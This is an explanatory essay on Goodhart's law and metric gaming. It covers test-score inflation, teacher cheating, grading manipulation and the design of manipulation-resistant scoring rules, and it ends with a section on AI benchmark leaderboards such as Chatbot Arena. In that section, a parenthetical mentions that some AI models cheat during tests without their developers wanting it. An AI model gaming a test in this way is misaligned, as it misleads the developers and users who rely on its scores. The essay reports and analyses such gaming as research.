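Writers on AI alignment often compare adversarial examples with Goodhart's law. In *The Goodhart Game*, the LessWrong contributor John_Maxwell (2019) objects that the comparison is little more than an aid to intuition. He argues that in Goodhart's law, the AI itself chooses an input to maximize something and may happen to choose one that it misjudges, but nobody is choosing inputs because the AI will do badly on them. He grants that adversaries and optimization might both push a model away from the data it handles well, but considers that ordinary distribution shift.

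He also argues that any classifier with errors is open to attack. If one model is 99% accurate and an unrelated model is 99.9% accurate, the first is wrong in about 10 of every 11 cases where they disagree, so searching for disagreements quickly finds its mistakes. The commenter Gurkenglas replied that such mistakes may look nothing like any picture an attacker would start from. John_Maxwell answered that he counts any deliberately found mistake as an adversarial example. His argument works under that broad definition, but it doesn't show that a classifier with a few errors must fail when its inputs change slightly.

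He is right on the main point, that Goodhart's law does not require an adversary. But one of the four kinds of failure Manheim and Garrabrant describe does involve one, so the objection cannot apply to the whole law.

Even without an adversary, optimization can make the same changes as an attacker. Suppose the 10,000 pixel weights are instead the weights of 10,000 irrelevant features included in a proxy by mistake, and the proxy also includes one feature that does improve the target, with a weight of 1. An optimizer that maximizes the score, and can change each feature by up to 0.02, gains 0.02 from the useful feature and 2 from the irrelevant ones, so about 99% of its gain is error.

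The result depends on which changes are easy to make. If the optimizer instead faces a limit on the total straight-line distance it can move across all the features, the best step gains equally from the real feature and the irrelevant ones. An attacker with the same limit would change only the irrelevant features, because the attack is pointless if the target improves too. An optimizer that ignores the target may therefore still improve it somewhat.

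The comparison therefore rests on more than intuition, but defences against small changes won't necessarily work against an optimizer. A classifier that withstands changes of up to 0.02 per pixel is not guaranteed to withstand larger ones, and an optimizer need not stay close to its starting point.

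## How can a measurer tell that a metric has been manipulated?

Robust methods need a number from the measurer, such as the share of scores that are bad or how far people have moved the scores. The measurer cannot get this number from the scores alone, because learning and gaming can produce the same scores. Suppose the towns of Easton and Weston give the same test, on which an honest score x equals the target t, and scores in both towns start with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In Easton, better teaching raises every pupil's t by 0.5. In Weston, pupils learn nothing more, but coaching adds 0.5 to every score. Both towns now have an average score of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.

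A loss of information can be just as hard to detect. Suppose that t in a third town, Norton, has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.8, and that gaming adds an amount that averages 0.5, has a standard deviation of 0.6 and is unrelated to t. The variances add up to 1, so if both parts are normally distributed, Norton's scores have the same distribution as the other towns'. But R² is 0.64 in Norton and 1 in Easton and Weston. Any set of scores could have arisen without gaming, because some distribution of t would produce it. A measurer who judges a rise too large to be true is therefore using outside knowledge of how fast pupils usually learn.

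Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, proved a version of this limit for American health insurers, which can earn more from the government by reporting extra diagnoses. In their worked example, an insurer whose enrollees truly have a condition at rate d* reports the rate d that maximizes

d − λ (d − d*)²

where λ is how strongly the insurer is deterred from gaming, roughly the inverse of gaming ability. The best choice is d = d* + 1/(2λ), but the government sees only d. A reported rate of 10% could come from an honest insurer with a true rate of 10%, from an insurer with no real cases and a λ of 5, or from anything in between. The data therefore set a minimum for λ and no maximum.

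The insurer that reports the highest rate is not always the one that has inflated its rate the most. An insurer with a true rate of 5% and a λ of 10 reports 10%, while one with a true rate of 12% and a λ of 30 reports 13.7%. The second reports a higher rate but has added only 1.7 percentage points, compared with 5 for the first. Searching for outliers can also fail, because gamed data may not look unusual if gaming is common or each change is small.

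Chang and colleagues showed that the government can still rank insurers by λ if it can estimate what each would have reported for the same patients. The insurers must face the same rewards and costs, and the patient records must be unmanipulated and cover every relevant difference between the insurers' enrollees. Even then, the ranking shows which insurers game more than others, but not how much any of them games. If every insurer had the same λ, they would all tie, however inflated their reports were.

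### Comparing with a measure that carries no reward

In the early 1990s, Kentucky introduced a state test and gave schools financial rewards and sanctions based on the results. The legislature required the test to reflect the frameworks of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of American pupils and publishes no results for individual schools. Koretz (2015) explains in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* that this made NAEP an ideal check on the state test. If pupils had really become better readers, their scores should have risen on both tests.

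After two years, fourth-grade reading scores had risen by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on Kentucky's state test and not at all on NAEP. Koretz and Sheila Barron examined the third year's results in RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998) and found that gains in fourth- and eighth-grade mathematics were about four times as large on the state test as on NAEP.

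A gap like this can appear without anyone cheating. Suppose a state test covers only half of the curriculum, and teachers neglect the other half. If pupils gain 10 points on the tested half and lose 10 on the rest, the state score rises by 10, while the target and an outside test that covers everything do not change. Each answer still reflects what the pupil knows about the question. Koretz calls this *reallocation*. He reserves *coaching* for preparation that exploits incidental features of a test, such as memorizing that the sides of a right-angled triangle are often 3, 4 and 5 instead of learning Pythagoras's theorem.

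Both are easier if the questions are predictable. Over five years, New York's eighth-grade test had 12 questions on one standard about percentages, and 11 of them took one of two forms. Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) found in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* that Kentucky teachers gave test preparation and familiarity much more credit than improved knowledge for their schools' first gains.

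Two tests can also diverge when nobody has gamed either. In the 1970s, Iowa pupils' scores fell nearly twice as fast on one low-stakes test as the same year groups' scores did on another a year later. Koretz and Hamilton (2003), in *Teachers' Responses to High-Stakes Testing and the Validity of Gains*, warn that even meaningful gains may carry over only partly to another test, so a simple comparison of trends is useful only when the gap is very large. Kentucky's gaps are large enough, but the gap would be too small if a state test rose one and a half times as fast as NAEP. Even a ratio of four to one does not prove that exactly three-quarters of Kentucky's gain in mathematics was inflation, since NAEP may have missed some real learning.

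Pupils may also try less hard on a test that does not count. In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) point out that a constant lack of effort should not bias a comparison over time. They found that between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores in Texas rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the ethnic group, but by only about 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP. However, if pupils had started to try harder only on the state test, its scores could have risen without coaching.

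Changes in who takes the check can also affect its results. If scores are normally distributed, leaving out the weakest 5% of pupils raises the average of the rest by 0.11 standard deviations, which is equal to most of the NAEP gain in Texas. Critics raised this problem when Kentucky's fourth-grade NAEP reading scores rose between 1994 and 1998. According to Education Week (1999), a review for the federal statistics agency concluded that excluding pupils with disabilities had only a "modest" effect, and that the rise was significant even in the worst case. Extra exclusions from NAEP make its gains look larger, so they tend to hide inflation on the state test.

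The comparison misses any gaming that works on both tests, such as training in general test-taking skills. It also cannot show which schools are responsible if the check has no school-level results. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Developing More Effective Test-Based Accountability* describes a plan for "self-monitoring assessments", which include extra audit questions in the main test so that researchers can trace inflation to individual schools. The ordinary questions can also help detect inflation. Koretz cites evidence that pupils gain more on material that earlier tests emphasized.

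A check is less useful once people have a reason to do well on it. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, call NAEP "low-stakes, but not no-stakes" and describe its growing role in public accountability. Education Next's *Revelations from the TIMSS* argues that about half of the gains on NAEP are probably an illusion, because they are two to three times as large as American gains on two international tests whose organizers have no political stake in the results. Koretz treats the gap between NAEP and one of those tests, TIMSS, as an unusually large example of the differences between low-stakes tests. His reading seems more plausible, since a school that prepared its pupils for NAEP would get no published score in return. But settling the matter would take another check, and people might have a reason to do well on that one too.

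AI researchers also use this approach when they write new questions to check a published test. It assumes that the measured party behaves the same way during the check as at other times. Volkswagen's cars violated this assumption because they could detect an emissions test and behave differently during it.

### Traces in the answers

Teachers who alter pupils' answer sheets can leave evidence in the answers. *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) looked for it in standardized test results from third to seventh graders in Chicago's public schools. A teacher who fills in or corrects answers in a hurry may give many pupils identical answers to a run of questions, or leave weak pupils with hard questions right and easy ones wrong. The class's scores also jump, then fall back the following year when no one alters the pupils' answers. Jacob and Levitt's algorithm looks for suspicious answers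 and unexpected score changes together.

Either sign alone is weak evidence. A class can do unusually well through luck and then fall back, and many pupils can give the same answers because their teacher covered one topic thoroughly. But if each sign appeared in 5% of honest classes and the two were independent, only one honest class in 400 would show both. If 3% of all classes showed both, chance would explain very few of them.

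Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4% to 5% of elementary classrooms each year. The frequency of cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. This supports their interpretation of the answer patterns as cheating, because coincidental patterns should not become more common when teachers have more to gain. They were particularly critical of rules with a sharp cut-off between success and failure.

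Chicago's school system later tested the algorithm more directly by retesting more than a hundred classes under close supervision. Scores fell sharply in the flagged classes, while classes with large gains but ordinary answer patterns largely kept their gains. The answer patterns therefore helped to distinguish cheating from good teaching among classes with similar score gains. NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?* summarizes both the retest and the original study.

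The 4% to 5% estimate is a minimum because the method can miss a teacher who changes only a few scattered answers in each paper, or a class whose scores don't fall the next year because its next teacher also cheats. It also doesn't detect coaching or reallocation, since the pupils answer the questions themselves. Scores in Chicago could therefore have been inflated much more than the cheating estimate suggests.

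The teachers in the original data also had no reason to evade the algorithm, because it did not yet exist. If a district punishes every class the algorithm flags, its output becomes another score that teachers want to influence, and those who know how it works can avoid long runs of identical answers. A supervised retest is harder to evade, but a district can afford to retest only some of its classes.

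### Bunching just past a threshold

If a reward depends on reaching a particular score, the measurer can look for manipulation around that score. When scores are honest, the number of people at each score usually changes smoothly around the pass mark, because few people can control their score to the exact point. A shortage of scores just below the mark and a matching surplus just above it suggest that someone has raised scores from below the mark to above it. Economists call the surplus *bunching*.

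To estimate how many scores have been moved across the pass mark, researchers fit a smooth curve to the scores further away and use it to predict how many should fall just below and just above the mark. Suppose the curve predicts that 1,000 pupils will narrowly fail and 1,000 will narrowly pass, but the real numbers are 600 and 1,400. The natural explanation is that graders raised the scores of 400 pupils who should have narrowly failed, or 40% of that group, enough for them to pass.

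Teachers at the pupils' own schools graded the Regents Examinations, New York's high school exit exams. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) found systematic manipulation of scores just below important cut-offs. According to the abstract of an earlier version, which appears in the University of Michigan's *Jacob on Educational Test Score Manipulation in NBER Working Paper* (2016), teachers had inflated about 40% of the scores near the cut-offs.

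Bunching can have innocent causes. A grader might recheck papers that narrowly fail and correct mistakes, although checking only those papers still biases the results upwards. The table that converts raw points to final scores might make some scores more common than others. Pupils might also work just hard enough to pass, though few could aim so precisely.

In New York, a change in grading makes the last explanation unlikely. The Fordham Institute's *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation in New York* reports that all of the tampering appeared to end soon after grading was centralized. Pupils had as much reason to pass as before, so this suggests the graders were responsible. It also quotes the suggestion that manipulation may have been a "cultural norm" that spared pupils the consequences of failing. Graders may therefore manipulate scores even when they gain nothing themselves.

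Bunching reveals only manipulation that stops near a threshold. Coaching that adds 5 points to every score moves the whole distribution and leaves it smooth. The method also cannot identify individuals. In the example above, 400 of the 1,400 pupils who just passed should have failed, but the distribution does not show which ones.

Graders who know that someone is looking for bunching can hide it. They could give each favoured pupil a different number of extra points, so that the raised scores spread over a wider range instead of forming a spike. This would mean adding more points per pupil, which might deter some graders, but the absence of a spike would then be only weak evidence of honest grading.

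### From inflated averages to lost information

Kentucky's results are strong evidence of score inflation, but they do not show that the state test had become less informative, because uniform inflation leaves R² unchanged. To measure informativeness, the measurer needs both the score and the target, or a good substitute for the target, for each of many pupils or schools.

The educational psychologist E. F. Lindquist predicted this kind of loss in 1951, well before Campbell or Goodhart. In a passage that Koretz quotes, he warned that widespread use of a test would reduce its correlation with what it was supposed to measure, because the tested behavior would become the real objective of teaching.

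Suppose that y is an unrewarded measure of the same target, and that whatever else affects x is uncorrelated with whatever else affects y. Then

corr(x, y) = corr(x, t) × corr(y, t)

If two tests, x and y, have independent errors and each has an R² of 0.80 with the target, then each has a correlation of 0.89 with the target and 0.80 with the other test. If gaming then lowers the R² of x to 0.50, the correlation between the tests falls to 0.63. A measurer who knows the R² of y can calculate the new R² of x from that correlation. But if the same gaming affects both tests, they can agree perfectly and both be poor guides to the target.

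Klein and colleagues collected roughly this type of data. They gave three other tests, two in science and one in mathematics, to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools a few weeks after the pupils took the state reading and mathematics tests.

| Tests compared | Correlation across pupils | Correlation across schools |
|---|---|---|
| Outside tests with each other | 0.53 to 0.57 | 0.71 to 0.88 |
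| State tests with outside tests | 0.42 to 0.53 | −0.07 to 0.21 |
| State mathematics with state reading | 0.81 | 0.85 |

The state tests predicted reasonably well which pupils would do well on the outside tests, but barely predicted which schools would. This may be because some schools prepared pupils for the state tests more intensively than others. If preparation raises every pupil's score in a school by the same amount, their ranking within the school stays the same, but the school's average reflects both knowledge and preparation. Differences in preparation could also explain why the two state tests agreed so closely with each other.

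Schools with more pupils from poor families did considerably worse on the outside tests, with correlations of −0.66 to −0.76, but this relationship nearly vanished on the state tests. Klein and colleagues think it plausible that schools with many poor or minority pupils spent more time on test preparation. If so, gaming was most intense where achievement, the target, was lowest. Statewide results are consistent with this. The gap between white and black pupils grew slightly on NAEP but shrank on the state test, until it was about half as large as on NAEP. Some of the narrowing could be because strong pupils had reached the state test's maximum score.

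Klein and colleagues were reluctant to draw conclusions from 20 schools not chosen to be representative. With so few schools, an observed correlation of 0.1 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.5. The study also had no comparable figures from before the test carried rewards, so although the results suggest that the state test was a poor guide to differences between these schools, they give no evidence that it had once been a better one.

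In Florida, by contrast, a Manhattan Institute report found a very strong correlation between high-stakes and low-stakes test results, both for score levels and for year-to-year gains. The correlation between gains is the stronger evidence. Score levels can correlate well simply because pupils or schools differ a lot in the target, but gaming that varied between schools and affected only the high-stakes test should have weakened the correlation between gains. High stakes therefore do not always make a test uninformative, even in a state that the Manhattan Institute describes as having the most aggressive high-stakes testing program in the country.

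Later outcomes can serve as the second measure, but only if the score does not determine them. In New York, pupils had to pass the exams to graduate from high school, and inflating a pupil's score raised the chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points. A measurer who used graduation to check the exam would therefore have counted the effects of manipulation as evidence that the exam worked. Using advanced course-taking as the check would have given a different impression, because inflating a score lowered the chance of taking those courses by roughly 10 percentage points.

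## Can the measurer keep a metric informative by changing how it is used?

A measurer who suspects manipulation can rely on the score less, without having to catch anyone. The scores then become more informative, but as with retraining, the manipulation returns if the measurer goes back to relying on them more.

### Announcing a rule and keeping to it

Economists speak of *commitment* when a measurer announces a rule, lets people respond, and then applies the rule as announced, even if the new data favour a different one. Frankel and Kartik worked out which weight a measurer should commit to in their linear model of gaming, x = t + m b g. Suppose that m and both variances are 1, that t and g are uncorrelated, and that both average zero, which only removes a constant that the measurer could subtract anyway. If the measurer estimates t as b x, then

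mean squared error = (1 − b)² + b⁴

The first term is the error from relying on the score too little, and the second is the error that gaming adds. The table instead splits the same total into lost information and misreading. Lost information is the error that would remain if the measurer used the best linear estimate from the scores, and misreading is the extra error from using a different weight.

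| Weight b | What the measurer does | Lost information | Misreading | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ignores the score | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.59 | Commits to the most accurate weight | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 |
| 0.68 | Retrains until the rule fits its own data | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 |
| 1 | Trusts data from before anyone had a reason to game | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Giving the score a naive weight of 1 is no more accurate than ignoring it. Retraining removes most of the error and settles at 0.68, the performatively stable weight, but a lower weight is more accurate.

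The error from misreading is at its minimum of zero at 0.68, so its curve is flat there, while the error from lost information still falls as the weight is cut. Cutting the weight by 0.01 therefore removes 0.0064 of error from lost information and adds only 0.0004 from misreading. A cut of 0.1 removes about 0.064, ten times as much, but adds 0.036, about ninety times as much. Economists call the gain first-order, because it grows in proportion to a small cut, and the loss second-order, because it grows with the square of the cut. Some cut is therefore always worthwhile, and the measurer doesn't need to find the exact optimum, since any weight between about 0.49 and 0.68 beats retraining.

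Frankel and Kartik proved that the best committed weight is lower than any positive weight at which retraining could settle, whatever the correlation between t and g. With no correlation, it is at most about 21% lower. Commitment then improves accuracy only modestly, reducing the error by 9% in the example and by 4% if m is 10. It can reduce the error far more if the people with the lowest targets are the best at gaming. In an extreme case, retraining settles on a rule barely better than ignoring the score, while the best committed rule is almost perfect.

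The advice reverses if the measurer cares enough about gaming ability itself. With m = 1 and no correlation, this happens once gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of the mixture the measurer wants to know. It can also reverse if the measurer wants high scores for their own sake, for example because pupils work harder to get them.

Keeping to the rule may be harder than finding it. Once the measurer uses a weight of 0.59, a regression on the new data gives a weight of 0.74, higher than even the retrained weight. An analyst would report that the organization is underusing its data, which would be correct for the data in hand.

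A measurer can also trust a metric too little. *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* reports an experiment in which managers could base decisions on market prices that other people might have manipulated. Managers made worse decisions when they suspected manipulation, even if nobody had manipulated the prices. In the linear model, a measurer who cut the metric's weight to 0.2 would have an error of 0.64, twice that of one who retrained.

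### When several measurers compete

The main objection to underusing data is that a lender or college with many rivals has an incentive to use the data more heavily. Suppose every lender uses a weight of 0.59. Borrowers respond to the market as a whole, so one small lender can switch to 0.74 without changing how anyone behaves, and its error falls from 0.289 to 0.258. Its rivals have the same incentive. As they follow, borrowers manipulate more, and every lender ends up with a weight of 0.68 and an error of 0.318. Frankel and Kartik expect the same of colleges that use admissions tests, and suggest that more competition between colleges would make admissions less accurate.

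Their advice is therefore most useful to a measurer so large that people respond to its rule in particular, such as Google with its search rankings. In a competitive lending market, a regulator could make every lender more accurate by requiring all of them to put less weight on credit scores, for example by limiting how much interest rates may vary with the score. But each lender would gain from breaking the limit, and the regulator would need to know roughly how much borrowers differ in their ability to game the score. Lenders could agree among themselves to use a lower weight, but that would be collusion.

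A regulator might do better to control what goes into the score. Frankel and Kartik cite a model by Bonatti and Cisternas (2019) in which firms set prices using a score based on consumers' past behavior, and are free to use it as they like. The firms learn more about consumers if the score gives recent behavior less weight than its accuracy seems to justify, because consumers then have less reason to distort their behavior.

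### Combining several metrics

The economist Ian Ball analysed this kind of arrangement in *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019). In his model, an intermediary such as a credit bureau sees several features of each person and combines them into one score. People can manipulate these features to different degrees. The bureau commits to a formula, but the lender does whatever is best given the score.

Suppose that a lender has the gameable metric from the table and a noisier one that nobody can manipulate, with an R² of 0.5. If the lender sees both and keeps retraining, it settles on weights of 0.59 for the gameable metric and 0.21 for the other, with an error of 0.205. If it could commit to fixed weights, the best choice would be 0.50 and 0.25, with an error of 0.188. Now suppose that the lender sees only a combined score, in which the bureau weights the gameable metric 1.8 times as heavily as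 the other, instead of the 2.9 times that the lender would choose. The lender can scale this score up or down but can't change the ratio, and its error is 0.193. The combined score therefore provides most of the benefit of commitment without requiring the lender to commit, but only if the lender can't get the two metrics separately.

Using more metrics also spreads out the incentive to manipulate them. With two equally gameable metrics that each get half the weight, retraining settles at an error of 0.152 instead of 0.318, even if the same people are good at gaming both. This assumes that inflating each metric takes separate effort, and the second metric doesn't help if one trick raises both.

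### Measuring how hard each metric is to fake

To choose such weights, the measurer has to know how easily people can change each metric. Björkegren and colleagues estimated this in their Nairobi experiment by paying people to change the metrics. Their app imitated "digital credit" apps, which decide whom to lend to by analysing how applicants use their phones. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so they paid participants cash instead.

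The researchers randomly chose which behavior to reward and at what rate, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call, so they could attribute differences in behavior to the payment. Some rates were negative, and in control weeks the app paid a flat amount. To imitate what people might learn over time, the researchers also ran focus groups on the easiest ways to change each behavior and discussed such methods with participants at enrolment.

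The estimates assume that changing a behavior by d actions has a quadratic cost, c d²/2, so someone paid p per action will change it by p/c. Participants sent about 25 more texts a week for each extra US cent per text, which implies a c of about 0.04, though this is rough because the standard error was 16 texts. In the full model, which allows for differences between people, c is 0.035 for outgoing texts and 0.48 for outgoing calls, so an extra cent per call adds only about two calls a week.

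The researchers then trained two rules for each outcome. The standard rule predicted the outcome from unrewarded behavior, while the manipulation-aware rule predicted it from the behavior that the rule itself would produce. For income, the rules paid the following amounts, in cents per action:

| Behavior | Estimated c | Standard rule | Manipulation-aware rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing calls | 0.480 | 0.625 | 0.542 |
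| Outgoing texts | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Incoming texts | 0.037 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Evening texts | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |

The manipulation-aware rule reduced the weight on outgoing texts by almost three-quarters, but the weight on calls by only 13%. The simpler approach of leaving out every easily manipulated behavior sometimes reduced accuracy in the researchers' simulations because it discarded useful information.

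In the October 2025 version of the study, Björkegren and colleagues compare the rules across eight outcomes. When participants could see the formula, the typical error was $4.13 for manipulation-aware rules and $4.64 for standard ones, an 11% improvement that is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.02). The 2020 version reported 13% for three outcomes. For income alone, the errors were $3.48 and $3.68, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.5). Several of the eight outcomes were themselves measures of phone use, such as the number of texts sent in an earlier week. A standard rule for predicting such outcomes probably relies on behavior that is easy to fake, so the average may exaggerate the benefit for something like income.

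Across all eight outcomes, the researchers' model of behavior predicted an error of $4.02 for the disclosed manipulation-aware rules, which was close to the actual error. It predicted $7.78 for the standard rules, but gaming did much less damage to them than predicted.

Few organizations could run such an experiment, so the researchers also asked 171 people to guess how Kenyans would respond to each payment. In an appendix from August 2026, Björkegren and colleagues predict that an income rule based on these guesses would have an error of $3.64 once disclosed, compared with $3.59 for one based on the experiment and $3.88 for the standard rule. The guesses did not help for intelligence. These figures are predictions from the same model of behavior, and nobody has tested the survey-based rules on real participants.

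### Making acceptance partly random

A sharp cut-off gives people just below it a strong reason to manipulate their scores. Frankel and Kartik cite an argument by Mark Braverman and Sumegha Garg for accepting people partly at random instead, so that a slightly higher score only slightly raises the chance of acceptance.

In the earlier example, t is spread evenly from 0 to 2 and candidates deserve to pass if it is at least 1. When only half of them could raise their scores, every cut-off from 1 to 1.5 misjudged one candidate in eight. Suppose the cost of manipulation is proportional to the points added, and half a point costs as much as passing is worth. Suppose also that the chance of passing rises steadily from zero at a score of 0.75 to 100% at 1.25. Another 0.1 points raises the chance by 20 percentage points and costs 20% of what passing is worth, so nobody gains from manipulating. Only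 candidates between 0.75 and 1.25 can get the wrong result, which happens to them a quarter of the time on average. The rule therefore misjudges one candidate in sixteen, half as many as the sharp cut-offs.

Two candidates with the same score can now get different results, which may be hard to defend. The measurer also has to keep holding the lottery even though everyone's score is honest and shows exactly who deserves to pass. Braverman and Garg recognize this problem and suggest that policymakers could make the scores themselves noisier, which may be easier than forcing institutions to keep a lottery going.

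In *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind*, Jagadeesan and Viviano (2025) reach a similar rule for scientific journals. In their model, a journal wants to publish findings that are surprising enough to deserve readers' attention. A researcher who has seen the true result can exaggerate it, but larger exaggerations place a greater burden on the researcher. Readers take published findings at face value. If the journal used a sharp cut-off, researchers whose results fell slightly short would exaggerate just enough to reach it.

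The best rule in the model raises the cut-off for guaranteed publication and makes the chance of publication rise gradually just below it. Researchers whose results fall between the old and new cut-offs exaggerate a little, and the journal tolerates this because their findings deserve publication anyway. The harm from a slight exaggeration is second-order, as it was for a small cut in the weight. But the gradual slope makes researchers exactly indifferent between exaggerating and reporting honestly, and the result assumes that they then choose whichever the journal prefers. The journal also has to know how burdensome exaggeration is for them.

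Jagadeesan and Viviano also find that preventing all manipulation is not always worthwhile. A journal could accept only experiments with an analysis plan fixed in advance, which in their model leaves no room for exaggeration. But if such experiments are expensive, researchers won't run them unless the journal promises to publish many unsurprising results. The journal may then do better to accept some cheaper studies that researchers could have manipulated.

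### Keeping the rule secret

People can't tailor their behavior to a formula they don't know. When the Nairobi app told participants only the type of person it would reward, such as high earners, 38.5% of the estimated changes in behavior were in the direction the formula rewarded, compared with 75.4% when participants could see the formula.

But secrecy can fail suddenly. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a digital lender's decisions for several months, then took $30,000 in one day and vanished. Secrecy may also be unlawful, since European data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions.

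A metric can lose more information when its formula is partly secret than when it is fully public. If only some people know the formula, they gain an advantage in gaming the metric that did not exist before, much like pupils who get coaching when only one in ten receives it.

A measurer who keeps a rule secret can still prepare for a leak by choosing a rule that accounts for manipulation. When the formula was hidden in Nairobi, the manipulation-aware rules had a typical error of $3.71, compared with $3.78 for the standard rules, so the protection did not reduce accuracy.

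### Audits and penalties

An audit checks some scores more thoroughly, as Chicago did when it retested classes under supervision. If those found manipulating face a penalty, manipulation becomes more expensive. It also becomes more equal if the penalty grows with the square of the inflation. In the linear model, a party then inflates its score by

b / (1/(m g) + a)

where a is the chance of an audit multiplied by the severity of the penalty. With m and b at 1 and no audits, parties with gaming abilities of 1 and 4 inflate their scores by 1 and 4 points. With a = 1, they inflate them by 0.5 and 0.8. The gap between them, which is what hides the target, shrinks from 3 points to 0.3.

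To have this effect while auditing only one party in a hundred, the measurer needs a penalty a hundred times as severe as if it audited everyone. A more severe penalty does more harm to honest parties who are wrongly accused. If 5% of parties manipulate, and an audit catches every manipulator but wrongly accuses 2% of honest parties, more than a quarter of the accused will be honest.

People also learn how auditors work. Björkegren and colleagues cite *Slippery Fish* (2019), in which Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak studied a ban on selling an endangered fish in Chile. More enforcement could teach vendors how the inspections worked and help them get around the ban. An audit is also useful only if it can establish what the score would have been without manipulation. A measurer who could do that cheaply for everyone would not need the proxy.

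### Rewarding real improvement

The measurer can try to direct effort towards the target instead of discouraging effort on the score. In *Designing Evaluation Rules That Are Robust to Strategic Behavior*, Kleinberg and Raghavan asked when a rule can lead people to put effort into improving rather than gaming. They found that if any reasonable rule can do this, so can a linear rule, which scores people by a weighted sum of the measured features.

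Suppose an hour of study raises a pupil's test and homework marks by 2 points each, an hour of preparing to cheat raises only the test mark, by 3, and an hour of copying raises only the homework mark, by 3. If only the test counts, the pupil gains more by cheating than by studying. If both marks count equally, an hour of study adds 2 points to the average while an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5, so the pupil studies, even though neither mark is hard to fake.

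If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, no weights would lead a pupil to study. Splitting an hour between them would add 2.5 points to each mark, more than an hour of study would add to either. The teacher would have to make cheating harder or find another measure. Pupils also differ, so weights that lead one to study may leave another, who has a friend to copy from, better off cheating.

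### What stricter rules cost honest people

A rule that anticipates manipulation can force people to manipulate their scores to get what they already deserve. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller, Dragan and Hardt (2018) defined the *social burden* of a rule as the average effort or money that deserving people must spend for the rule to accept them. They showed that a measurer who raises a cut-off to regain accuracy also raises this burden. The burden can fall more heavily on groups who start with lower scores or find it harder to raise them.

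In the version of the cut-off example where everyone can raise their score by up to 0.5, a cut-off of 1.5 means that half of the deserving candidates have to manipulate their scores to pass. Averaged over all deserving candidates, the effort this takes equals a quarter of what passing is worth. If manipulation takes twice as much effort for one group, its members can add only 0.25 points, and a quarter of its deserving candidates fail.

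Relying less on the score reduces manipulation. In the linear model, the resources each person puts into manipulation are proportional to b², where b is the score's weight, so cutting the weight from 0.68 to 0.59 reduces them by about a quarter. Under the gradual rule, which uses a lottery between 0.75 and 1.25, no candidate would have a reason to manipulate, but one deserving candidate in sixteen would fail by chance.

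## Do AI leaderboards still rank models correctly when developers compete on them?

Developers of AI models compete for places on public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on a shared test, or *benchmark*. A high place attracts customers and press coverage, and a leaderboard has too many readers for any one of them to weaken that incentive by relying on it less. The target t is how good a model is at some kind of work, the score x is its result on the test, and the measured party is the developer. (Some models also cheat during a test without their developer wanting them to, which is a separate problem.)

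A developer's score can rise because its model has become better at the work, or for three other reasons. In *task-specific training*, the developer trains the model on material that resembles the test, which improves it at that type of task but perhaps at nothing else. In *test leakage*, test questions or answers get into the training data, so the model can recall the answers instead of working them out. In *selective reporting*, the developer tests several versions and publishes only the best result.

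Test questions often leak into training data by accident, because developers train on much of the public web and many tests are posted there. Developers may train a model for specific tasks to climb the leaderboard or to give customers what they want. Selective reporting requires a decision about what to publish, but a developer who picks the best of several versions may just be trying to release a good product.

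### The best of 27 equal models

Suppose a developer tests several versions of a model that are all equally good, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error. The best score will then exceed the true level by an amount that depends on the number of versions. The last column of the table assumes the error has a standard deviation of 11 points, which is realistic for the leaderboard discussed below.

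| Versions tested | Expected excess of the best score, in standard deviations | In points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 |

If every developer tested 27 versions, all the scores would rise by about 22 points and the ranking would be no less accurate on average. The ranking becomes less accurate when developers test different numbers of versions, just as differences in gaming ability make a measure less informative in Frankel and Kartik's model. A developer that tests 27 versions has an advantage of only 5 points over one that tests 10, but 22 points over one that tests a single version.

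In practice the versions differ, so part of the gain is real. If their true abilities also have a standard deviation of 11 points, the highest score among 27 versions is expected to be 31 points above the average, and half of that lead is real.

### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, which started in 2023, shows its users two answers to their prompt from anonymous models and asks which is better. It turns these "battles" into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength π and assumes that

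P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

The published score is a rescaled logarithm of π. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that some developers tested many unreleased models under anonymous labels and did not have to publish the scores. Meta tested 27 variants this way shortly before it released Llama 4, Google tested 10 in early 2025, and academic labs tested none. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

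"The Leaderboard Illusion" tested what a developer could gain from multiple entries by submitting the same model twice. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

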